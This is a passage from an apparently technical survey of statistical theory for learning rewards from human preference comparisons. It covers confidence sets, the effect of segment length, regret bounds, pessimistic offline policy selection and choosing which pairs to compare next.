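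The results change as S grows. The next table shows half the width of each set's range for the first weight, ignoring the limit S, for 5,700 comparisons in the same proportions and δ = 0.05. The ellipsoids use a negligible λ, and the last column includes the factor of 2.

| S | Earlier radius | Published radius | Exact average | Hessian ellipsoid | Design-matrix ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
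| 2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 5.9 |

For each S, the published likelihood-ratio set is smaller than both the variance-based set and the classical ellipsoid on the same data, and its size barely changes as S goes from 2 to 8. A learner that is unsure about S can therefore choose a high value with little loss of precision, as long as it uses the set itself. The Hessian ellipsoid nearly doubles in width over the same range. The design-matrix ellipsoid is a reasonable choice at S = 2, where it is only 30% wider than the likelihood-ratio set and takes much less computation to update, but at S = 8 it is more than twenty times as wide.

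## How segment length and reward scale change the size of the set

The regions in the last two sections grow with S because the largest reward gap that the assumptions allow is S times the largest norm of a difference vector. Longer segments have larger difference vectors, so they raise this limit too. But unlike a change in S, a change in segment length also changes the data, with two opposite effects. A larger difference vector makes the reward gap depend more strongly on θ*, while a larger reward gap makes the answer more predictable and therefore less informative.

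### What one answer is worth

Each comparison adds σ′(⟨x, θ*⟩)xxᵀ to the Hessian at θ*. In an example with a single feature of true weight 1, the first segment collects 0.2 more of the feature per step than the second. After ℓ steps, the difference vector and the reward gap are both 0.2ℓ, so each comparison provides information (0.2ℓ)²σ′(0.2ℓ) about the weight. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1, by the usual large-sample formula.

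| Steps | Reward gap | First segment preferred | Slope σ′ | Information per answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 | 10,100 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 | 228 |
| 20 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.283 | 354 |
| 40 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.021 | 4,660 |
| 60 | 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 | 0.0009 | 113,000 |

For short segments the slope hardly changes, so information grows with the square of the length. For longer segments the slope falls exponentially, faster than the square grows, so information declines. Setting the derivative of z²σ′(z) to zero gives z·tanh(z/2) = 2, so the best gap is z ≈ 2.4. If the time spent watching is the main constraint, it is better to maximise information per step, which lowers the best gap to about 1.5, where people prefer the better segment 82% of the time.

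The table describes the worst direction, in which every extra unit of difference also adds to the gap. For the delivery robot with θ* = (2, −1), if two segments differ by (0.1, 0.2) per step, the effects of the extra distance and the extra energy cancel, so the gap is zero at any length. One answer then carries information 1.25 along that direction after 10 steps and 20 after 40 steps. If the segments instead differ by (0.2, −0.1) per step, a vector of the same length that points along θ*, the gap is 5 after 10 steps and 20 after 40. The information is then 0.03 after 10 steps and less than a millionth after 40. Comparisons of long segments therefore provide a lot of information about how people trade one feature against another, provided that the total rewards are nearly equal, but very little about how much people care overall.

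Segment length affects the regions from the previous sections differently. The radius of the design-matrix ellipsoid is proportional to √κ, so with segments of ℓ steps its width is roughly proportional to √κ/ℓ. It is narrowest when the largest gap the assumptions allow is 2.4, even if the gaps in the pairs people see are much smaller. For the likelihood-ratio set, doubling the length adds only d log 2 to β², and the rest of the set's size depends on the answers people give.

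### Ratings of equal segments

Du and colleagues work out how this trade-off affects regret when raters give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down to each of the m equal segments of an episode. Episodes last H steps, and rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, with a separate weight for every state-action pair. A segment's total reward is thus at most z = Hr_max/m in absolute value, and z replaces the largest reward gap in the formula for κ.

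The learner computes the regularised estimate from all ratings so far. If φ is the feature sum of a trajectory, then with high probability the estimate of its total reward is off by at most

√κ · ν · ‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}

where V is the design matrix of the rated segments. The factor ν comes from the variance-based inequality of Faury and colleagues together with self-concordance, and it depends on the segment length only through powers and logarithms. The exponential part enters only through √κ, as in the design-matrix ellipsoid for comparisons.

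To choose a policy, the learner adds random noise to the estimate, with a spread that matches this radius, and follows the best policy for the perturbed rewards. (This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which a learner explores by acting on a random plausible guess.) The regret bound inherits the radius and so contains the factor

√κ ≈ exp(Hr_max/(2m))

For an episode with Hr_max = 8, √κ is 55 if a person rates the whole episode and 3.1 if they rate each quarter separately.

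### The exponential lower bound

An upper bound might be loose, so Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every algorithm that contains a factor of this kind. Their hard case has several starting states. In each, one action leads to a good state, where the reward is r_max at every step from then on, and all other actions lead to a bad state, where the reward is (1 − ε)r_max. The learner has to find the right action for each starting state.

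Every segment in this environment has a total reward close to z, whichever action the learner took. If z is large, nearly all ratings are thumbs-up. The two kinds of segment differ by εz in total reward and by about σ′(z)εz in thumbs-up probability. Dividing the square of the difference in probability by the variance of a rating, σ′(z), gives the evidence in one rating, ε²z²σ′(z). This is the same product of square and slope as in the table above.

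Over K episodes there are Km ratings, so the learner can't reliably tell good from bad if ε is smaller than about 1/(z√(Kmσ′(z))). A wrong choice costs εHr_max per episode. Multiplying by K, and using Hr_max = mz, gives a regret of order

√(Km/σ′(z)) ≈ exp(Hr_max/(2m)) · √(Km)

The learner must answer the question separately for each starting state and action, which contributes another factor of √(|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The formal theorem has ½ − c₀ in place of ½ in the exponent, for any constant c₀ between 0 and ½. It also requires K to be at least of order e^z, because for smaller K even ε = ½ may be too small to detect.

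Cutting a trajectory into more segments tightens the bound only up to a point. With Hr_max = 50, the quantity √(m/σ′(z)) falls from about 7 × 10¹⁰ for one segment to 39 for ten and 15 for 25, then rises to 21 for 100. Once the slope σ′(z) is near its maximum of ¼, a rating of half a segment carries a quarter as much information about a reward that all steps share as a rating of the whole segment, so the two halves together carry only half as much. The best total per segment is again about 1.5. Du and colleagues emphasise the exponential part and conclude that more segments significantly speed up learning, which is true when segments are long but not in general.

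### When the person reports the sum

Du and colleagues find that the number of segments, m, hardly matters if the feedback is instead the segment's total reward plus noise, with an independent error of variance up to 1 at each step. Their upper bound is of order |S||A|√(HK) and their lower bound is √(|S||A|HK), and neither depends on m except through logarithms.

A segment of H/m steps has a feature sum proportional to H/m and a noise variance of H/m. The information in one report is therefore proportional to (H/m)²/(H/m) = H/m, and the m reports in an episode together give information proportional to H, whatever the value of m. A binary rating differs because its slope falls when the segment's total reward is large, and its variance doesn't shrink in proportion to length when the segment is short.

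In the experiments with ratings, Du and colleagues used 9 states, 5 actions, episodes of 100 steps, r_max = 0.5 and 30,000 episodes, and averaged 20 runs for each of nine values of m from 1 to 100. Regret fell rapidly as m increased. They describe going from 20 segments to 1 as a change from exp(2.5) to exp(50), but this leaves out r_max. With r_max included, the factor exp(Hr_max/(2m)) rises from 3.5 to 7 × 10¹⁰. Regret can't have grown nearly that much, since no policy loses more than 100 per episode, or 3 million in total. With c₀ = ¼, the lower bound applies to this setup from m = 10 upwards, and it would take about 6 × 10²¹ episodes for the bound to apply at m = 1. At small m, the experiment can therefore show only the very start of learning.

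On a smaller problem with 3 states and 1,000 episodes, regret under sum feedback stayed almost the same for small m and decreased slightly for large m, as the theory predicts.

### Linear features

A table of rewards is impractical when there are many states. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the results to rewards that are linear in d known features. Their upper bound for ratings has the same exponential factor, with d in place of the table size. The lower bound is

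exp(Hr_max/(2m)) · d√(Km)

up to a constant, with no c₀ in the exponent. It holds for r_max ≥ ½ and sufficiently large K. The hard case again has a high reward at every step whatever the learner does, and hides d − 1 unknown signs in small deviations from it. If the learner also has to discover how actions change the state, the upper bound acquires a further term that is polynomial in d and H.

Liu and colleagues ran experiments with 30 states, 6 actions, episodes of 24 steps, r_max = 0.1 and 20,000 episodes. Regret decreased substantially as m rose from 1 to 24, which they attribute to the steeper part of σ. The numbers do not fully support that explanation, because the largest possible total reward for an episode is only 2.4, so the exponential factor falls from 3.3 to 1.05 while √m rises from 1 to 4.9. A more likely cause is that the noise the algorithm adds to the estimate contains the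 factor ν, which includes powers of the segment length, so the learner explores far more than it needs to when segments are long.

### Unequal segments

Liu and colleagues also let the learner look at each finished trajectory and cut it wherever it likes before the ratings arrive. If one segment is long and the rest are short, using the worst slope for all of them would waste the information in the short ones. Their design matrix therefore weights a segment of ℓ steps by σ′(ℓr_max), the smallest slope possible at that length. The regret bound then contains, for each episode, the sum

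Σᵢ 1/σ′(ℓᵢr_max)

over its segments. Since 1/σ′ is convex, the sum is smallest, for a given number of segments, when all lengths are equal. For 24 steps and r_max = 0.5, four segments of 6 steps give 89, whereas one segment of 12 steps and three of 4 give 434. The long segment accounts for 405 of that. A second term in the bound, the sum of the squared lengths, is also smallest for equal cuts.

In the experiments, equal segments had the lowest regret with both four and six segments per episode, and regret generally rose as segment lengths became more uneven. But with r_max = 0.1, even cutting 24 steps into segments of 21, 1, 1 and 1 raises the sum above by only 28%. The algorithm's added noise, which depends on the length of the longest segment, probably explains more of the difference in regret than the sum does.

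The paper leaves open whether equal cuts are best or only look best in this kind of analysis. They may not be best if the aim is to estimate θ* and not just to earn reward. For the machine that alternates between two steps, every two-step segment has the same feature sum, so their ratings reveal only the sum of the two weights. Ratings of one-step and three-step segments cut from the same trajectory reveal both weights. The regret bound doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on accurate totals for whole trajectories, and a trajectory's feature sum is the sum of its segments' feature sums.

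### Which dependence matters

Segments of one trajectory aren't independent, since the second starts where the first ended. Du and colleagues cite this as a reason why proofs for whole-trajectory feedback do not carry over. But the dependence is harmless for the confidence set, as it is when pairs are chosen adaptively, because each segment is already fixed when the person rates it. Liu and colleagues allow the choice of where to cut to depend on the whole trajectory, as long as it is made before the ratings come in.

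Liu and colleagues also correct a step in the earlier proof. Du and colleagues define the variance of a rating given what is known before the episode starts, but the segments' contents aren't known then, so the variance isn't σ′ at the segment's total. Liu and colleagues condition on everything known immediately before each rating, which gives the right variance.

Dependence between the answers is a more serious problem. Suppose a person ranks three segments, A above B above C, and the learner records the ranking as three separate comparisons. Given the first two answers, the third is certain, so its noise no longer averages to zero and the proof fails.

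The link between segments does complicate the regret bounds, which involve the policies as well as the answers. The learner updates its policy only between episodes, so it measures all m segments of an episode against the same old design matrix, and several nearly identical segments can each count as new. Both papers therefore apply the determinant argument to whole episodes, which adds a factor to the bounds when λ is small. They must also compare a policy's expected feature sum with the one it actually produced. This difference averages to zero over an episode, but not over a later segment once the earlier ones are known, so they use whole episodes here too.

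### From ratings to comparisons

Both papers study ratings of single segments, and their results need some translation before they apply to comparisons. The range gets worse. As with whole trajectories, the difference between two segments can be twice the largest total of either, so for segments of ℓ steps √κ grows like exp(ℓr_max) instead of exp(ℓr_max/2). (If all rewards are between 0 and r_max, the range is the same for both.)

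The lower bound doesn't carry over to comparisons, because its hard case relies on segments with high total rewards, and a comparison depends only on the difference between the totals. Take two segments with totals of 4 and 3.6. They get a thumbs-up 98.2% and 97.3% of the time, whereas in a direct comparison people prefer the better one 60% of the time. Estimating the gap of 0.4 to a given accuracy takes about 46 times as many ratings as comparisons. With totals of 8 and 7.6, it takes about 2,400 times as many, because the ratings become less informative while the comparison stays the same.

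This cancellation is an advantage when the totals are large and similar, though it is usually described as a weakness. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, treats preferences as weaker feedback than observed totals because they only contain information about the difference between two trajectories.

Comparing segments is an advantage over rating them only if the pairs are well matched. Comparing every segment with one that is worth zero is equivalent to rating it, so the exponential factor returns. Random pairs fall between these two cases. Suppose the two segments' rewards differ at each step by an independent normal amount with mean zero. The typical gap then grows with √ℓ, not ℓ, and some pairs are always close by chance. If the gap has a standard deviation of 8, the average slope is 0.049, compared with 0.0003 at a gap of exactly 8. Average information about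 the length of θ* still falls as segments get longer, but only like 1/√ℓ, and information about trade-offs between features grows like √ℓ. The worst-case constant κ is therefore very pessimistic for such data.

### Avoiding the exponential

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that κ is especially harmful when rewards are dense, because the largest total reward then grows in proportion to the length of the episode. It instead has people compare two actions in the same state, judging each by the reward it leads to if all later actions are optimal. A bad action that one can quickly make up for then produces a small gap even in a long episode. However, an irreversible mistake still produces a large gap, and the rater has to imagine optimal behaviour they have not been shown, which is much harder than judging a clip.

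The other way is to control the pairing. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study language models that answer prompts, with people comparing two answers at a time. According to them, all earlier guarantees for learners that collect comparisons as they go needed a number of comparisons exponential in R_max, the width of the reward range, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. Their algorithm needs only a number polynomial in R_max.

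Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to how an error in preference probability is converted into an error in reward, which requires dividing by the slope of σ at the reward gap between the two answers. Several earlier methods compared an answer from the current policy with one from a fixed reference model. As the policy improves, its answers beat the reference almost every time, whether they are excellent or just decent, so the comparisons no longer show how to improve the policy further.

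Their algorithm replaces the opponent instead. It works in intervals. Within an interval, the second answer always comes from the same policy, called the sampler, and the learner looks for a policy that beats the sampler as often as possible. The result becomes the sampler for the next interval. The central lemma concerns an answer y whose reward is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's answer. Let y* be the best possible answer. Then

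reward gap between y* and y ≤ 20R_max · (difference in their probabilities of beating the sampler's answer)

The factor is linear in R_max because y lies where σ is still reasonably steep, or below that point. If y* is much better than y, it beats the sampler's answer noticeably more often than y does, and the reward gap is at most R_max. If they are close, the slope between them isn't small. The lemma doesn't cover answers whose reward exceeds the sampler's by more than 1, but a policy that produces such answers is a real improvement and a better opponent for the next interval. Only about R_max improvements of that size fit within the reward range.

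This result is consistent with the exponential lower bound. In that hard case, a person rates one segment against a fixed standard that the learner can't change, whereas here the learner changes the standard repeatedly. The two results also differ because Chen and colleagues guarantee a good policy, not a small confidence set, so their learner doesn't need to find out exactly how bad a terrible answer is.

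With linear rewards, comparing through intermediate segments can also shrink the confidence set. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the gap between two segments whose rewards differ by 8. Almost all direct comparisons give the same answer, and the variance of the estimate after N answers is about 2,983/N. If the learner can find three segments in between, with rewards spaced 2 apart, it can estimate each of the four smaller gaps with N/4 answers and add them up. The variance is then about 152/N, so the learner needs about a twentieth as many answers for the same precision. For a gap of 12 split into five links of 2.4, it needs about one five-hundredth as many. With links of a fixed size, the number of answers needed grows with the square of the gap, while with direct comparisons it grows exponentially.

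A confidence set reflects this saving only if it accounts for each comparison's own slope. The likelihood-ratio set and the Hessian-based regions do this, but the design-matrix ellipsoid does not.

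## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

After collecting the comparisons, one still has to choose a policy. Many values of θ* are consistent with the answers, and the best policy can depend on which value is correct.

### From a set for θ to an interval for a policy

Let φ(π) be the expected feature sum of a trajectory generated by policy π. A learner that knows how actions change the state can compute φ(π) or estimate it by simulation. The policy's expected total reward is ⟨φ(π), θ*⟩, so the difference in expected total reward between two policies is ⟨z, θ*⟩, where z is the difference between their expected feature sums.

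If θ* lies in the ellipsoid ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β, the error bound for pairs of segments applies to pairs of policies too:

|⟨z, θ* − θ̂⟩| ≤ β‖z‖_{V⁻¹}

No narrower interval would cover the whole ellipsoid, because the parameter θ̂ − βV⁻¹z/‖z‖_{V⁻¹} lies on its boundary and attains the lower end.

The intervals for all pairs of policies hold simultaneously whenever the ellipsoid contains θ*. A learner that searches through many policies needs this because the policy with the highest estimated reward is often one whose reward is overestimated, and a separate 95% interval for that policy would not account for the search.

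### Two policies

Take the running example with 5,700 comparisons, 4,560 along (1, 0) and 1,140 along (0, 1), and let S = 2 and δ = 0.05. The constrained estimate is (1.099, 0.405). The design-matrix ellipsoid lets the first weight vary by ±0.31 and the second by ±0.63. There is a current policy and there are two alternatives, A and B, with these expected feature sums relative to it:

| Policy | Difference in features | Estimated gain | Interval for the gain |
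|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1.10 | 0.78 to 1.41 |
| B | (0, 3) | 1.22 | −0.67 to 3.10 |

A greedy learner, which maximises the estimated reward, picks B. Pessimism means choosing the policy whose worst-case value over the confidence set is highest, and that is A. For an ellipsoid, the pessimistic rule maximises

⟨φ(π) − v, θ̂⟩ − β‖φ(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹}

where v is the expected feature sum of a reference policy, here the current one.

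A would still be preferred with conventional 95% intervals, whose lower ends would be 1.03 for A and 0.86 for B, so the preference doesn't come from loose constants. But a much too large set does change the decision. At S = 8, the design-matrix ellipsoid allows ±5.9 for the first weight, so A's worst case is −4.8 and the rule keeps the current policy. The likelihood-ratio set allows only about ±0.26 at the same S, and the rule still picks A.

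### What pessimism guarantees

Compare the chosen policy with any other policy π. If the set contains θ*, then

- the chosen policy's true gain over the reference is at least its worst-case gain,
- its worst-case gain is at least that of π, because the rule maximises this quantity,
- the worst-case gain of π is at least its true gain minus 2β‖φ(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹}.

So the chosen policy falls short of π by at most 2β‖φ(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹}. In the example, this bound is 0.63 for A and 3.8 for B. To do nearly as well as the best policy, the learner needs data about that policy and the reference, but not about all the bad policies. The greedy rule lacks this guarantee because it may pick a policy that the data barely cover, and its loss relative to π can be as large as β times the norm of the difference between π and the policy it picks.

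Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for prompts and answers, where one answer is the whole trajectory. Let Σ be the average of xₜxₜᵀ over the n comparisons and L the bound on the norm of an answer's features. Written out in full, their bound on the error of the constrained estimate, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λS² ), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LS) + e^(LS))

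The expected loss of the pessimistic policy relative to the best policy π* is at most a bound of the same form multiplied by ‖φ(π*) − v‖, measured in the norm of (Σ + λI)⁻¹. The coverage condition requires the data to make this norm small for π*, but not necessarily for other policies.

The theorem gives no value for the constant C in the bound, so one can't compute the set from it, whereas the likelihood-ratio radius has explicit constants. The printed γ is also too large because it uses LS instead of 2LS, the same error that makes the κ of Pacchiano and colleagues too small. Zhu and colleagues use 2LS in their theorem on rankings, which includes pairs as a special case. In their version for trajectories of H steps, the printed γ is 1/(2 + e^(−2HLS)), which lacks the growing exponential and is therefore at least 1/3, although the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4.

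The theorem on rankings covers a common practice in language-model training, where a person ranks K answers and the developers split the ranking into pairs. The round-by-round argument fails for these pairs, but with a fixed dataset the proof can treat each ranking as one independent unit. The bound then has the same form, with n as the number of rankings. Splitting wastes information, and in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, using the likelihood of the full ranking gave more accurate estimates than using the pairs, especially at K = 9.

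### How the plain estimate fails

Zhu and colleagues prove that, for some four-action problem, the greedy policy based on the likelihood estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. For the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most C log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ.

A simpler case with three options shows how this can happen. People compare the first option with the second n times, but the third with the second only once. Each pair has its own feature. The first option is truly better than the second by 1 and the third is worse by 1, so the third wins its only comparison 27% of the time. When it does, and n is large, the constrained estimate for S = 2 puts the first option about 1 above the second and the third about 1.73 above it, because only the bound S limits the third option's weight. The greedy learner then picks the third option, which is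 2 worse than the first. Its expected loss therefore stays near 0.54 however large n becomes. The pessimistic learner, with the second option as its reference, picks the first once n is large enough, because a single comparison doesn't rule out that the third could be much worse than the second.

The estimate still converges in the norm of the theorem. The error in the third option's weight is 2.73, but only one comparison in n + 1 tested it, so it adds about 2.73/√n to the distance. Zhu and colleagues find the same pattern when they simulate their four-action problem 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. The estimation error shrinks and the pessimistic policy's loss goes towards zero, but the greedy policy doesn't become good. They connect the greedy policy's failure with a 2022 observation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the true reward first rises and then falls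 as one optimises a policy more strongly against a learned reward model.

These examples rely on poor coverage. If the comparisons test every direction well, the greedy policy is good too. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/n) on every problem whose coverage norm is at most Λ. Pessimism achieves this rate, so only the constants can improve. However, those constants include the exponential factor 1/γ.

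### Near-maximisers of the likelihood

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) construct a confidence set without the parameter vector and design matrix that an ellipsoid requires. Given any class of reward functions that contains the true one, the set includes every function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum. For linear rewards, it has the same form as the likelihood-ratio set. The slack ζ is a constant times log(M/δ), where M measures how many distinct patterns of preference probabilities the class can produce at a resolution of 1/n. For linear rewards, log M grows like d log n. The constant again has no stated value.

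The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories, where the worst case ranges over all reward functions in the set. Its loss relative to a target policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√( c · C² κ² log(M/δ) / n )

where c is another unspecified constant. The concentrability coefficient C expresses how well the data cover the target. For a candidate reward function, take its error in the reward gap between two trajectories. C is the largest value, over all candidates, of the ratio

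(average error between target and reference trajectories) / (root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data)

or zero if no candidate makes this ratio positive. A large C means that some candidate predicts the data's reward gaps well but misjudges the target policy.

For linear rewards, C is at most ‖φ(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}, which is the coverage norm of Zhu and colleagues with λ = 0. Zhan and colleagues thus recover the earlier guarantee up to logarithmic factors. In the two-policy example, Σ is diag(0.8, 0.2), so the norm is 1.1 for A and 6.7 for B. The same guarantee therefore takes 36 times as many comparisons relative to B as it does relative to A.

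### Covering steps is not enough

When the learner observes the reward of every step, theorems about fixed datasets commonly require the data to contain each state and action of the target policy often enough. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough when people compare whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. In some problems, the data cover single steps well, but every method's expected loss stays above a fixed positive number no matter how many comparisons it has.

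A dataset can contain every action at every step and still not determine the best policy. Consider a two-step task in which the agent chooses a or b at each step, and b is always worth 0. The dataset contains only the trajectories (a, b) and (b, a), equally often, so each action appears in half of the data at each step. Comparing these trajectories reveals only whether a is worth more at the first step or the second. If a is worth 1 at both steps, the best trajectory is (a, a). If a is worth −1 at both steps, the best is (b, b). The comparison labels have the same distribution in both cases, so any policy learned from them has an average loss of 1 across the two.

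It is enough for the dataset to contain the target policy's whole trajectories. If R is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data, then C is at most √R, provided the reference is the distribution of the other trajectory in each pair. This condition can be very demanding. If the target always chooses a over ten steps, but the data come from a coin flip between a and b at each step, the target's trajectory has probability 1/1,024 in the data, so √R = 32. A linear model with one feature per step needs much less coverage, because it can combine information about each step from different trajectories. The coverage norm for the same target is √5, about 2.2.

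Zhan and colleagues also treat the case where the learner doesn't know how actions change the state. They build a second confidence set for the transition probabilities and plan for the worst combination of rewards and transitions in the two sets. For the transition probabilities, the data only need to cover single steps.

### Why pessimism needs a reference policy

Comparisons can leave a constant shift in reward unknown, so a rule that chose the policy with the highest worst-case reward, computed for each policy on its own, would include that shift in every worst case. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every difference vector is ±(0, 1), so the data give no information about the first weight. As λ goes to zero, the uncertainty about either action's own reward grows without limit, while the uncertainty about the difference between their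 rewards stays bounded.

Leaving in an unknown amount that all policies share can make pessimism ineffective. Suppose the gains of A and B each include the same unknown amount, which the ellipsoid limits only to ±20. An ellipsoid combines independent uncertainties by adding their squares, so the penalties become √(20² + 0.31²) = 20.00 for A and √(20² + 1.89²) = 20.09 for B. The difference of 0.09 is smaller than B's estimated lead of 0.12, so the rule now picks B, as the greedy learner did. Subtracting the reference removes the shared amount before the rule computes the penalty.

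The choice of reference affects the outcome. With B as the reference, B's worst-case gain is 0 and A's is −2.03, so the rule picks B. Zhu and colleagues' remark that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the resulting policy therefore holds for a greedy policy but not for a pessimistic one. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

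Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution of one of the two trajectories in each pair, for a reason that follows from the proof above. The reference has a gain of 0 under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain can't be negative. If the set contains the true reward, the chosen policy is at least as good as the behaviour that produced those trajectories, and this holds without any coverage condition. (If the learner estimates the reference's average reward from the dataset, the guarantee weakens by a term of order 1/√n.)

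### Approximating the worst case

Finding the best policy against the worst reward function is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the limit on the likelihood with a penalty and training a policy network against a reward network. The reward network is trained to give the policy the lowest possible score relative to the reference while still fitting people's answers. They give the gradients for both networks but report no experiments.

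Language-model developers more often penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, usually using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Zhu and colleagues regard this as one way to implement pessimism. It is a rough substitute, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved and not on how well the comparisons have tested the move. If A and B were equally far from the current policy in KL divergence, they would receive the same penalty and the learner would pick B.

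A KL penalty is a better substitute for the worst-case step if the comparisons come from the policy that the penalty keeps the learner close to. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), the learner imitates an expert's demonstrations, collects comparisons of trajectories from the imitating policy, and then maximises the estimated reward with a KL penalty for leaving that policy. The paper proves that this method finds a near-optimal policy without a worst-case step. The proof assumes that the expert is already close to optimal, so the learner has little to gain from trajectories that the data cover poorly.

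*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses an error that occurs when a learner joins pieces of different trajectories. In its toy example, one recorded trajectory goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 5, and another goes from state 1 through state 4 to state 6. A third starts elsewhere and goes from state 4 to state 5. The true reward for that last step is 2, but the estimate is 3, so the learner prefers the route 1, 4, 5, which is not in the data, to the better recorded route 1, 3, 5.

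Their method trains a sequence model to imitate the recorded actions, given the estimated reward remaining in the trajectory. A second term in the training objective favours actions with high estimated long-term value, and its weight rises during training. They also train several reward models and average their normalised outputs. This average can still be too high, so it is not a worst-case estimate. Their theorem applies to a different algorithm, which plans against the least favourable reward in a likelihood-based set. They leave joint optimisation of reward and policy to future work.

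Tu and colleagues test the method on simulated walking and running robots, using preference labels from crowdworkers. The table shows normalised scores averaged over nine datasets, where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation given the estimated reward to come | 67.5 |
| Standard offline learning on the learned reward (IQL) | 73.3 |
| Best earlier method (FTB) | 77.4 |
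| Imitation combined with value estimates, in an existing form | 78.3 |
| The full method of Tu and colleagues | 82.9 |

The method has the best score on five of the nine datasets. It averages 80.3 without the normalisation and 79.6 with a constant weight on the value term. On harder tasks with a simulated hand, it averages 49.1, compared with 38.1 for IQL. The scores for IQL and FTB come from earlier publications, so small differences may not be meaningful. The experiments support keeping a policy near recorded trajectories when the learned reward is unreliable. They don't test confidence sets, because the method doesn't build one.

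### When the data cover few directions

If the target policy differs from the reference policy in a direction that no comparison has tested, the concentrability coefficient can be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no finite bound on the loss relative to the target policy. The learned policy is still guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference, but a learner can satisfy this guarantee by returning the reference itself, as the pessimistic rule often does when there is very little data.

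A pessimistic rule can also avoid an untested change that would be good. If the delivery robot's speed and noise are linked in every comparison, the confidence set contains some parameters under which a quieter robot is worse at the same speed, and others under which a noisier one is worse. The rule therefore avoids both changes, even if people would greatly value a quieter robot.

The bound's guarantee relative to the best policy usually can't be calculated in advance, because its coverage term depends on which policy is best. The confidence set does allow a check afterwards. In the two-policy example, someone who adopts A could be giving up at most 0.12 + 1.91 = 2.03 relative to B. If that is too much, further analysis of the same answers may narrow the interval somewhat, but new comparisons along the second feature would help more. *OPRIDE* (2026) and *Preference Elicitation for Offline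 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combine confidence sets for the reward with pessimistic planning to choose such comparisons.

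## Choosing which segments to compare next

A confidence set shows which directions in parameter space the comparisons have tested poorly. A learner with a fixed dataset can only avoid policies that depend on those directions, but a learner that can request more comparisons can test them. Several algorithms use a confidence set to choose the next pair of segments.

### Asking where the set is widest

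Suppose the learner has a list of candidate pairs, each with its difference vector x. With an ellipsoid of radius β, the estimated reward gap of a pair is off by at most β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. The simplest rule is to ask about the pair for which this error could be largest. Since β is the same for every pair, that is the pair with the largest

xᵀV⁻¹x

The learner can apply this rule without knowing κ or S. The score doesn't depend on the answers either, so with a fixed list of candidates the learner could choose all its comparisons in advance.

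A new comparison multiplies det V by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, so the pair with the widest uncertainty also raises log det V the most. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to β^d/√det V, so for a given β the same pair shrinks the volume the most. Statisticians call a set of comparisons D-optimal (D for determinant) if no other set of the same size has a larger log det V.

In the running example with λ = 1, 40 comparisons along (1, 0) and 10 along (0, 1) give V = diag(41, 11), whose determinant is 451. An even split of the 50 comparisons would have given diag(26, 26), whose determinant is 676, and made the ellipsoid's area 18% smaller.

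Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if the learner can divide its n comparisons among the candidates in any proportions, the D-optimal proportions also minimize the largest xᵀV⁻¹x, which is the worst remaining uncertainty. Ignoring λ, that minimum is d/n. The even split achieves it, with 1/25 = 2/50 for both kinds of pair, while the actual split leaves the second kind at 1/10.

Finding the best whole number of comparisons for each pair is a hard combinatorial problem, but adding one pair at a time by the rule above works nearly as well. Each added pair raises log det V by less as the design grows, so this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten works from 2023 to 2025 on choosing which preferences to collect, and notes that several recent papers adapt D-optimal design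 to the task.

### Lopsided pairs

The matrix V does not account for how predictable an answer is. Suppose the learner in the running example can ask about x = (3, 0) or x = (0, 1). The scores are 9/41 = 0.220 and 1/11 = 0.091, so it picks (3, 0). But under the regularised estimate (0.973, 0.287), that pair has a reward gap of 2.9, so people would prefer the first segment 95% of the time.

The Hessian takes this into account. A new comparison raises log det H by log(1 + s), where

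s = σ′(⟨x, θ̂⟩) · xᵀH⁻¹x

if we hold the estimate fixed. With H = diag(8.96, 3.45), s is 0.0486 × 9/8.96 = 0.049 for (3, 0) and 0.245/3.45 = 0.071 for (0, 1). The learner now picks (0, 1).

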